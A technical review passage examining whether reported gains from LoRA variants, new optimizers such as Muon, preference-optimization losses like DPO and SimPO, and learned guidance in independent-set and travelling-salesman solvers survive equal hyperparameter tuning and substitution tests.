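Suppose λ is 1 for one method and 10 for another. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step removes 5% of the first method's remaining distance and 50% of the second's, so the second looks far better. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first removes 50% per step, while the second overshoots and ends each step four times as far away as it started. If each method gets a rate that suits it, 0.5 for the first and 0.05 for the second, both remove 50% per step.

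Measurements on Qwen3 partly fit this explanation. PiSSA's curvature at the start of training was about ten times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was about ten times lower. OLoRA and LoRA-GA, two other variants, had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature, but their best learning rates were only about 18 times lower. Curvature also changes during training, and Lee and colleagues measured it only at the start.

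He, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the same result in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, which covered 20 variants and more than 3,000 runs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with eight learning rates and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At the lowest rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.1% and LoRA 52.8%. When each method used its best rate, the top variant scored 75.59% and LoRA 75.51%, a difference of one problem out of the 1,319 in the test set.

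The agreement between the two studies is fairly strong evidence, because they used different models and mostly different ranks. But He and colleagues used only one seed, so their small differences mean nothing, though an 11-point gap that disappears is too large for the seed to explain. Lee and colleagues kept secondary settings fixed, such as how the learning rate changes during training, and these may suit some variants better than others.

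Equal tuning would narrow the gaps a little even without a common limit, because the best score from several trials varies less than the score from one. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 1 point, two identical methods with one trial each would differ by 1.1 points on average. With 20 trials each, the average difference would be about 0.6. This effect is much too small to explain why LoRA-GA's lead disappeared. The simpler explanation is that the variants mostly change how quickly a model learns at a given learning rate, while the model, the training data and the test limit how high it can score.

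### How much faster than AdamW?

Optimizers are a harder case, because part of the gain does survive. A better optimizer could save a large share of the cost of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. AdamW adjusts each internal number *w* separately:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}-\eta\lambda w$$

Here *m* is a running average of the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the error, and *v* is a running average of the squared gradient. Dividing by √*v* makes steps similar in size for numbers with large and small gradients, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, and λ now stands for its strength.

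Muon, like SOAP and Shampoo, works with a whole matrix at once. It splits the averaged gradient into separate directions, written *U*Σ*V*<sup>⊤</sup>, where Σ holds the strength of each direction, and then uses approximately *UV*<sup>⊤</sup>. This gives every direction roughly equal strength, so a few strong ones can't dominate the update.

Researchers usually express a new optimizer's advantage as a speedup over AdamW. They record the loss (prediction error on held-out text) the new optimizer reaches, estimate how much training text AdamW would need to reach the same loss, and divide that by the amount the new optimizer used. Papers have claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times for many optimizers.

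Wen and colleagues tested AdamW and ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale, and for the largest models they extrapolated from the smaller ones.

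Poor tuning of the baseline was a large part of the problem. Many papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. No competing optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Muon and SOAP were about 1.3 times as fast on small models and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters.

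The 1.2-billion-parameter models also scored about the same on ordinary benchmarks. Their averages across ten benchmarks were 67.15% with AdamW, 66.98% with Muon, and 66.70% with a modified AdamW.

Wen and colleagues found that comparing optimizers before the end of training can also mislead. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and as they do, an optimizer that was ahead halfway through training can fall behind.

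Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the speedup shrinks as models grow. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on a model with 190 million parameters. For larger models, they set the learning rate using a theory of how updates should change with model size, and made weight decay inversely proportional to the model's width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team kept the learning rate and weight decay the same for every model size, the advantage quickly disappeared.

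Speedups are very sensitive to tuning because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −α, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in computation 1/α times as large. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05, in which case a 2% difference in loss is equivalent to a 40% difference in computation. By the same calculation, speedups of 1.1 and 1.4 differ by only about 1.2% in loss, and a slightly wrong weight decay could easily raise loss by that much.

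Weight decay may explain much of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues found that a single value worked nearly as well as the best one for Muon in all their smaller tests, so they did not tune it for the larger models. They did tune AdamW's. According to Qiu and colleagues, keeping weight decay constant in this way happens to work well for AdamW but can be far from the best choice for Muon.

Several members of the original team later reached a similar view in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). They replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that fixes the overall size of each matrix and of each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW with Hyperball, but only about 10% faster with ordinary weight decay. The first study was therefore right that unequal tuning had exaggerated the claims, but its figure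 of 1.1 seems to reflect one way of setting weight decay rather than the limit of such optimizers.

### Evidence from larger models

Neither side tuned models as large as those companies now train, because one run can cost too much to repeat even a few times. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, covers models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for each piece of text. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW and kept working well with very large batches.

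However, the team did not tune each optimizer separately. They chose Muon's learning rate so that its updates had the same average size as AdamW's, and used a weight decay of 0.1 for every optimizer. Qiu and colleagues think matching update sizes is the wrong way to adjust Muon for larger models. If they are right, better tuning might increase Muon's lead, but it might also improve AdamW, so we can't tell from this experiment.

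Benchmark scores were less consistent than loss. In a 30-billion-parameter model trained with the same batch size for both optimizers, Muon and AdamW averaged 62.23% and 62.22% on coding, and 82.5% and 79.7% on mathematics. In the 72-billion-parameter model, where Muon used batches twice as large as AdamW's, Muon scored 4.5 points higher on coding and 3.3 points lower on mathematics.

Developers have adopted Muon for large models without waiting for a fully tuned comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with it. Their developers' choice suggests that Muon works reliably at that scale, but it doesn't show how much better Muon is than a carefully tuned AdamW, because nobody has published the same models trained both ways.

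It is also unclear whether an advantage in pretraining lasts through fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that AdamW overtakes Muon after fine-tuning once there is enough pretraining data, and that larger models reach this point with less data per parameter. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), however, reports that models pretrained with Muon scored higher on all four benchmarks after fine-tuning with AdamW, by 1.8 to 6.3 points. Its models had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on eight times the usual amount of data for their size, but AdamW may need even more data to overtake Muon. The averages cover three fine-tuning seeds but not repeated pretraining, so a lucky or unlucky pretraining run could have affected all four results.

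### What a user pays for the best score

An optimizer that improves a model more with each training example may also take longer to process each one. In Akhtar and colleagues' experiments, Muon had lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 comparisons where both used the same data. These covered two tiny language models, with 18 and 34 million parameters, and two image-recognition tasks. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language, by 3% to 7% on average over training. Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time, compared with less than a tenth for AdamW's.

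This result probably does not carry over to large models. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that good code can keep the overhead of such optimizers below 10%, and Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying their timings to other model sizes or software. Still, the result shows that an optimizer reported to need less data does not necessarily train in less time.

The LoRA variants also differ in memory use and training time, even where their scores are level. On the same hardware, He and colleagues found that DoRA used 75% more memory than LoRA. LoRAMoE, a variant that combines several LoRA modules, took 36.5 hours to train, compared with 4.7 for LoRA.

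A method that needs little tuning can be worth using even if its best score is no higher. Hyperball is an example. When Wen, Dang and colleagues varied a model's depth from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, about 3 with ordinary AdamW and about 4 with ordinary Muon. With Hyperball, a developer can therefore tune a small model and reuse its learning rate on a large one with less risk, which matters most when the large model is too expensive to tune.

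How easy a method is to tune depends on which learning rates the developer tries. Lee and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-1B cover 12 learning rates from 0.000011 to 0.0063. A developer who picked one of them at random, with a batch size of 64, would score 14.1% on average with PiSSA and 12.3% with LoRA, so PiSSA would seem the safer choice. But a developer who already knew that LoRA works well at high learning rates, and picked one between 0.0002 and 0.002, would average 18.2% with LoRA and 17.1% with PiSSA.

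Some variants may also have a higher peak score than LoRA. Lee and colleagues point to LoRA-One, which they did not test. Its developers compared it with LoRA over a wide range of learning rates and still found an advantage of about 2% on Llama models. That is larger than most of the differences that remained between variants in the retuning studies, and an independent team could check the result with the same kind of search.

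## Do the many methods for training language models on preferences really differ?

The methods probably differ less than their papers report, although one difference has held up on several larger models after careful tuning. Each method takes a language model that can already follow instructions and trains it further on pairs of answers, one that someone preferred and one they rejected. Researchers have published dozens of these methods since 2023, and their scores often bunch together. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), ten methods averaged between 8.78 and 9.18 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations, and the top two were the paper's own.

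### From preferences to a loss

The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which assigns a number *r*, the reward, to each answer *y* to a prompt *x*. They fit it so that the probability that people prefer *y*<sub>w</sub> to *y*<sub>l</sub> is σ(*r*<sub>w</sub> − *r*<sub>l</sub>), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. The language model then learns by trial and error to give answers with high rewards. A penalty of strength β grows as the model moves away from the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training.

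Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. Write π(*y*|*x*) for the probability that a model gives answer *y*. The model π* that best meets the RLHF objective satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

*Z*(*x*) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. The chance of a preference then depends only on probabilities that the language models themselves supply, and developers can train on it directly:

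$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\qquad L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model being trained, and Δ measures how far training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Before training, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31 when Δ reaches 10 and to 0.007 when it reaches 50.

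The loss never stops falling as Δ grows, so DPO can push a model towards never giving the rejected answer at all. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives this as one reason for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which aims for a fixed value of Δ:

$$L_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β at 0.1 the target is 5, and the loss rises again beyond it.

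Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) and requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin γ:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens. Averaging changes what β means. Suppose two answers of 100 tokens differ by 20 in total log-probability, which is 0.2 per token. With β at 0.1, a difference of 20 contributes 2 to the DPO formula, but only 0.02 to SimPO's. SimPO would need a β of 10 to have the same effect.

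### Twenty variants on school mathematics

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared these methods in about 240 training runs that used the same code, data and model family, Qwen 2.5 Instruct, in sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Li trained the models on some problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, and tested them on others.

The largest part of the study covered DPO and 19 alternatives at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. These are some of the results:

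| Method | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Lead over DPO | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

After Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons (*p* < 0.0026), no alternative was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function shifts scores by about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size, and advises developers to use plain DPO.

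ORPO's lead would have been statistically significant if it had been the only planned comparison, since its 95% interval without the correction runs from about 1 to 7 points. But the lead may not come from how ORPO handles preferences. ORPO combines its preference loss with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good answers. SFT alone scored 54.4% at this size, slightly more than ORPO.

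### From last place to first

The ranking at 1.5 billion parameters did not hold at 7 billion. Li's main comparison gives these GSM8K scores, in per cent:

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
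| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO and SFT swap places, with SimPO moving from last to first. But all columns except the final one use strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in a prescribed format. Under flexible scoring, which accepts the number wherever it appears, SimPO ranks fourth of five at 7 billion parameters.

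Formatting also explains the drop at 3 billion parameters. Without further training, the model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible. In Li's first runs at this size, SFT raised the strict score by 7 points but lowered the flexible score by 19. Much of the 50-point effect that Li attributes to model size may therefore be a difference in formatting.

A fault in the code that orders the training data also made runs with different seeds identical. Li fixed it and repeated the main comparison with three seeds at 1.5 billion parameters. At 3 billion, only DPO has two runs with the repaired code, which scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Each 7-billion result still amounts to one run, and SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at that size is about half the difference between the two DPO runs at 3 billion.

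Li trained only a small LoRA correction for the 7-billion-parameter models, while the main results for smaller models come from full fine-tuning. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li trained 3-billion-parameter models both ways and found little difference. But SimPO scored exactly 6.90% both ways, and the first full SFT run matched the LoRA run at exactly 18.04%. Such different procedures would rarely solve exactly the same number of problems, so the check is worth repeating.

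One reversal remains under flexible scoring, where SFT led DPO by 5.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and trailed it by 4.7 at 7 billion. Even this reversal may be due to the learning rate, which was 0.000001 in every run and possibly too low for LoRA. In the Gemma-3-1B results described earlier, LoRA did best at a rate about 600 times higher, and SFT with LoRA barely changed the strict score of Li's 7-billion-parameter model.

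The choice of benchmark affected the gaps between methods as much as model size did. At 1.5 billion parameters, the five methods' scores on GSM8K spanned 19.3 points, from SimPO at the bottom to SGRPO, a reinforcement learning method, at 58.0%. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, their scores spanned 0.54 points. That is less than the standard error of a single score, so SimPO's rise to second place on MATH is not evidence that it outperforms the methods ranked below it.

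Li takes the narrow spread as evidence that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. A simpler reading is that training on GSM8K had little effect on the models' other abilities. On three general benchmarks, every method's average was within 0.3 points of the 59.3% that the model scored without further training. The methods might still differ on MATH if developers used them to train models on similar problems.

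### Equal settings, unequal tuning

Li gave every method the same learning rate and gave DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO the same β of 0.1. The settings were therefore equal, but the tuning was not. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that the two settings interact. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to Δ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

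which is −β/2 at the start of training. Halving β therefore halves the initial gradient. In Kruzhilov's experiments, the measured gradients followed this rule to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β. AdamW, which Li used, hides part of the effect because it rescales each step.

SimPO's settings look especially unsuitable. Li describes the variants' settings as published defaults, but *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) gives the recommended ratio of γ to β as about 0.5 and uses a β of 2. Li used a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, a ratio of 5. At that ratio, the preferred answer's typical probability per token must be *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 150, times the rejected answer's before SimPO's formula treats the pair as even a toss-up. At the recommended ratio, a factor of 1.6 is enough. The 11.5-point deficit is solid evidence against SimPO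 with Li's settings, but much weaker evidence against SimPO when properly tuned.

Li argues that tuning is unlikely to change the overall conclusion. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) seems to support this, reporting good results "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". More recent evidence suggests that tuning matters more. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO alone, varying the learning rate and β. At 4 billion parameters, a judge model would prefer answers from the best setting to those from the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons. By the same measure, DPO's improvement over the SFT model it started from was smaller, at 73.3%, and the worst settings left the model worse than before.

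The same experiments suggest how a ranking of methods could reverse with model size. Nine settings were common to all the models, and their rankings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were negatively correlated with their rankings at 4, 8 and 14 billion in all six pairings. A method that keeps one setting at every size could therefore rise or fall in the ranking because that setting suits some sizes better than others. The individual correlations are rough, because Mahadik and colleagues ran each setting only once and two judge models ranked the settings differently at 0.6 billion parameters.

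### Is the loss function worth only one point?

The 1-point estimate does not follow from Li's results. It appears to come from the main comparison, where DPO, IPO and KTO scored within 1.2 points of each other at 1.5 billion parameters, but those runs had faulty seeds. After the seeds were fixed, the three methods spanned 3.2 points, and all three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs.

The 20-variant experiment was also too small to rule out larger effects. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but the standard deviation between seeds was typically about 2.2 points. With that much variation, five runs per method can reliably detect only differences of at least about 4.5 points, or about 7.5 after the Bonferroni correction. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 75 runs per method, even without the correction.

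Testing all the variants together is more sensitive than comparing each with DPO. Without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest scorers, the averages of the other 18 methods have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If those methods were equally good, variation between seeds would produce a standard deviation of about 1.1, and a figure as high as 2.4 would be very unlikely. Subtracting the expected noise leaves real differences with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points on this test. This suggests that the variants are not all equally good with these settings, though the data can't show which are best.

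This calculation relies on the reported variation between seeds, which is also puzzling. Li says that 12 of the 20 variants ended training with identical losses under all five seeds, apparently because of the same fault. Yet every variant has a standard deviation above zero, so it is unclear what differed between those runs.

### What separate tuning leaves

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight methods and tuned each one separately. They used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In most cases they tried at least six values of β with three or four learning rates.

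The best value of β differed widely between DPO and SimPO. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, DPO did best at 0.1 and SimPO at 20. On instruction following with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, DPO did best at 0.003 and SimPO at 1. Comparing the two methods at any shared value would therefore have been unfair to at least one of them.

Several reported differences between methods disappeared. ORPO normally combines SFT and preference training in one stage, and trained that way it won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with reference answers and the score is corrected for length. When SFT was run first and ORPO's preference loss was used alone afterward, it won 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. It also made no consistent difference whether a method scored an answer by the ratio of its probability to a reference model's, as DPO does, or by its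 odds, as ORPO does.

The difference that remained was between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss, as in DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depends only on the gap between the scores of the two answers. A pointwise loss raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected one's separately. These are the AlpacaEval 2 win rates after tuning, in per cent:

| Method | Type | Llama, 3 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
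|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 |

At 8 billion parameters, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. If the type of method made no difference, chance would produce this result once in 70 times. The researchers may have noticed the pattern before testing it, in which case that figure overstates the evidence, but the same pattern appeared with Mistral 7B and in the average over six mathematics benchmarks with the 14-billion Qwen model. Unequal tuning is an unlikely explanation, since the pointwise methods had at least as many tuning trials as the pairwise ones in most of the 8-billion comparisons, and often more.

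Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest a reason. Adding the same amount to both answers' scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but alters a pointwise one. Pointwise training therefore also adjusts the overall level of the scores for each prompt, which could use up capacity that the model needs to tell good answers from bad. On easy tasks the model would have capacity to spare, and on very hard ones neither type of training would do well. In tests on tiny artificial networks, the two types differed only at intermediate sizes. That fits the results, but it is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

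The two studies agree that DPO is hard to beat and that results on small models are a poor guide to how methods compare on larger ones. They differ on SimPO at 7 billion parameters. In Li's study, SimPO led DPO by 2 points on GSM8K under strict scoring but trailed it by 4.0 points under flexible scoring. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods on Qwen2.5-7B and also found SimPO 4.0 points behind on GSM8K. Neither their result nor Li's flexible scoring supports Li's advice to prefer SimPO at this size. The best β for SimPO was the highest that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, so a higher value might narrow the gap.

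Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Li's study. In a small later comparison, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found that IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO at writing product reviews in a particular user's style. A replication that tuned every method at every model size would take a lot of computing time. Li's whole study took about 235 GPU-hours, while the separately tuned comparison took 651 GPU-days, more than 60 times as long, though on older chips.

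## How much of a score comes from the heuristics around a method?

The heuristics around a method sometimes account for nearly all of its score. In several well-known systems, researchers replaced the trained part with random numbers or a simple rule, left everything else running, and found that the score barely changed. In other systems, the same replacement lowered the score substantially. Heuristic add-ons can hide a method's contribution because they often correct the same mistakes that the method is supposed to avoid, as cropping did in the bird example.

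### The substitution test

An ordinary ablation removes a part, but some systems cannot run with a part missing. A search program that asks a neural network which option to try next needs an answer of some kind. In a substitution test, researchers keep the whole system, replace the part credited with the gain by random values or a trivial rule, and score the result on the same items. If *S*(*g*, *h*) is the score with guidance *g* and heuristics *h*, the contribution of the learned guidance is

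$$\Delta(h)=S(g_{\text{learned}},h)-S(g_{\text{substitute}},h)$$

This contribution depends on *h*, so the same network may be worth 20 points with weak heuristics and nothing with strong ones.

The answer also depends on what replaces the network in the test. A network that beats random values provides some useful information, but a simple rule such as "try the nearest city first" might provide just as much. Finding out whether the training was necessary requires comparing the network with that rule.

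Researchers who replace a part of a system should retune the other settings, since developers usually choose those with the original part in place. They also need test items that the heuristics can't solve alone, because good and bad guidance will score the same if local search finds the best answer from any starting point.

### Random guidance for independent sets

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. An independent set is a group of vertices with no two joined by an edge, and the maximum independent set problem is to find the largest such group. If the vertices are exams and edges join exams that share a student, an independent set is a group of exams that can take place at the same time. No known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

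In 2018, Li, Chen and Koltun published an influential solver that combines a neural network with a tree search. The search keeps a list of partial solutions, in which each vertex is included, excluded or undecided. It takes one from the list and passes the undecided part of the graph to the network, which returns 32 maps, each giving every vertex a probability of belonging to the largest set. For each map, the solver works down from the most probable vertex, including each one and excluding its neighbours, until it reaches a vertex it has already excluded. It then adds the new partial solution to the list. A solution is complete when no vertex is undecided, and the solver reports the largest complete solution it finds in the time allowed.

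The solver also has two add-ons, both borrowed from KaMIS, a conventional program for this problem. Graph reduction shrinks the graph using rules that preserve at least one best solution. Local search improves a complete solution through small exchanges, such as removing one vertex to add two.

Reduction rules and local search can make the network irrelevant, as a path of five vertices, A–B–C–D–E, shows. The largest set with no two neighbours is A, C and E. A bad network might rank B first, which excludes A and C and leaves room for only one more vertex. But A has just one neighbour, so including A is never worse than including B, and a reduction rule can include A and delete B. C then has only one neighbour left, so the rule includes C and deletes D, leaving E to be included on its own. The solver has found the best answer without using the network. If the solver had instead started with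 B and ended with B and E, local search could still find the best answer by replacing B with A and C.

Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022), in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, rewrote this solver and replaced the network's output with random values. These are the average sizes of the sets it found:

| Graphs | Network, no add-ons | Network, reduction and local search | Random values, reduction and local search |
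|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs, 700–800 vertices | 37.13 | 43.90 | 44.02 |
| SATLIB (logic problems turned into graphs) | 340.50 | 426.25 | 426.48 |
| VC-BM (deliberately hard graphs) | 37.20 | 44.35 | 44.58 |
| DIMACS (graphs from a solver competition) | 57.68 | 76.49 | 76.51 |

The averages cover only graphs where the solver found an answer. Without the add-ons, it solved 2 of the 500 SATLIB graphs, even though the network had trained on graphs of that kind. With them, it solved all 500, whether the guidance came from the network or from random numbers.

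The last two columns differ in more than the guidance, because the random version also pruned its list of partial solutions and used a better rule for choosing the next one. Without reduction and local search, these two changes raised the number of SATLIB graphs solved from 2 to 211. The tiny leads for random values are therefore not evidence that the network did harm. But if the network had been contributing much, the two changes would have had to make up for its absence almost exactly on every kind of graph, which is unlikely.

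Some of the study's other ties are uninformative because reduction alone found the best possible answer on several types of random graph, as in the five-vertex example. The graphs in the first row of the table are better evidence because local search still improved the results there after reduction.

Böther and colleagues found the opposite with Learning What to Defer (LwD), a solver trained by reinforcement learning. Using random values in place of its network's output clearly worsened its solutions. However, they ran LwD without graph reduction or local search. Its network may have learned more than the other solver's, or it may have mattered more because no later step corrected the mistakes that random values caused. Running LwD with the KaMIS add-ons, both with its network and with random values, would help separate these explanations.

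A later comparison supports the first explanation to some extent. *Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) compared learned solvers with a simple rule that repeatedly takes the vertex with the fewest neighbours and deletes those neighbours. On random graphs with 1,000 vertices and an average of 100 neighbours each, the rule found sets of 60.6 vertices on average. LwD found 63.9, so its network added something beyond counting neighbours. LTFT, a newer learned solver, found 60.9, and a third, DIFUSCO, found 55.4. KaMIS found 66.6 on a single processor thread. The averages cover eight graphs, and the rule and the learned solvers each kept the best of 20 attempts.

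Wu and colleagues also found that LTFT picks vertices in an order similar to the simple rule's, which would explain why the two nearly tied. On graphs from real data, almost every method, including the simple rule, scored about the same, probably because those graphs were small or had few edges. Testing only on those graphs would not show the difference between an advanced solver and a trivial one.

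### Heatmaps and search for the travelling salesman

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city once. In one popular approach, a neural network produces a heatmap, a table that gives each pair of cities a probability of being neighbours on the best tour. A heatmap is not yet a tour. A program called Monte Carlo tree search turns it into one by drawing a starting tour that favours pairs with high values, then trying exchanges that remove a few connections and rejoin the pieces differently. It prefers connections with a high potential:

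$$\text{potential}=\frac{w}{s}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m+1)}{u+1}}$$

The connection's weight *w* starts at 100 times its heatmap value and grows when the connection takes part in an improvement. Here *s* is the sum of the weights of all connections from the same city, *u* is the number of times the search has used this connection, and *m* is the total number of moves. The first term favours connections that look good, the second favours those the search has rarely tried, and α sets the balance. If an exchange shortens the tour, the search keeps it. Otherwise it draws a new starting tour, and it continues until time runs out. Because the search updates the weights as it runs, it can partly make up for a poor heatmap.

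Most earlier papers compared heatmaps using the default search settings. *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) instead tuned the search separately for each heatmap and problem size, trying all 864 combinations of six settings on practice problems and keeping the best one for the test. It also included two substitutes for a learned heatmap. Zero contains no information, and GT-Prior uses only how each city's neighbours rank by distance. In optimal tours, about 44% of connections lead to a city's nearest neighbour, 26% to its second nearest and 13% to its third, so GT-Prior assigns those probabilities to the matching connections from every city.

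The results show how much longer the tours were than the best known ones:

| Heatmap | Origin | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No information | 0.66% | 1.16% | 3.79% |
| GT-Prior | Neighbour ranks | 0.50% | 0.85% | 2.13% |
| SoftDist | Distance formula | 0.43% | 0.80% | 2.94% |
| Att-GCN | Trained network | 0.69% | 1.09% | 3.02% |
| UTSP | Trained network | 0.90% | 1.53% | – |
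| DIFUSCO | Trained network | 0.33% | 0.53% | 2.36% |

UTSP did worse than Zero, which uses no heatmap, and Att-GCN matched Zero on 500 cities. But DIFUSCO, which uses the same kind of model as many image generators, roughly halved Zero's excess length on 500 and 1,000 cities. Learned guidance can therefore help even when the search is well tuned. GT-Prior's lead on 10,000 cities is less secure, because when the researchers used a different tuning program, DIFUSCO scored 2.06% and GT-Prior 2.07%.

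The search ran for the same time with every heatmap, but DIFUSCO first spent 3.6 minutes producing its heatmaps for the 500-city problems, compared with 1.7 minutes of search. GT-Prior needed almost no preparation, so its search could have run about three times as long in the same total time. The conventional solver LKH-3 found tours within 0.01% of the best known in 3.0 minutes, though that time comes from an earlier paper and was probably measured on different hardware.

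The search settings also changed how large the advantage of a learned heatmap appeared. In a separate comparison on 500 cities, the excess lengths were:

| Heatmap | Default search | Tuned search |
|---|---|---|
| SoftDist | 1.12% | 0.22% |
| DIFUSCO | 0.20% | 0.09% |

DIFUSCO leads by 0.92 points with the default search, but by only 0.13 after tuning. A paper that kept the default settings would report a large gain from the trained network, although anyone could get most of that gain by tuning the search. The best settings for 500 cities also suggest that the trained network adds less than the default scores imply. For all four trained heatmaps, the search did best when it shortlisted possible connections by distance instead of by heatmap.

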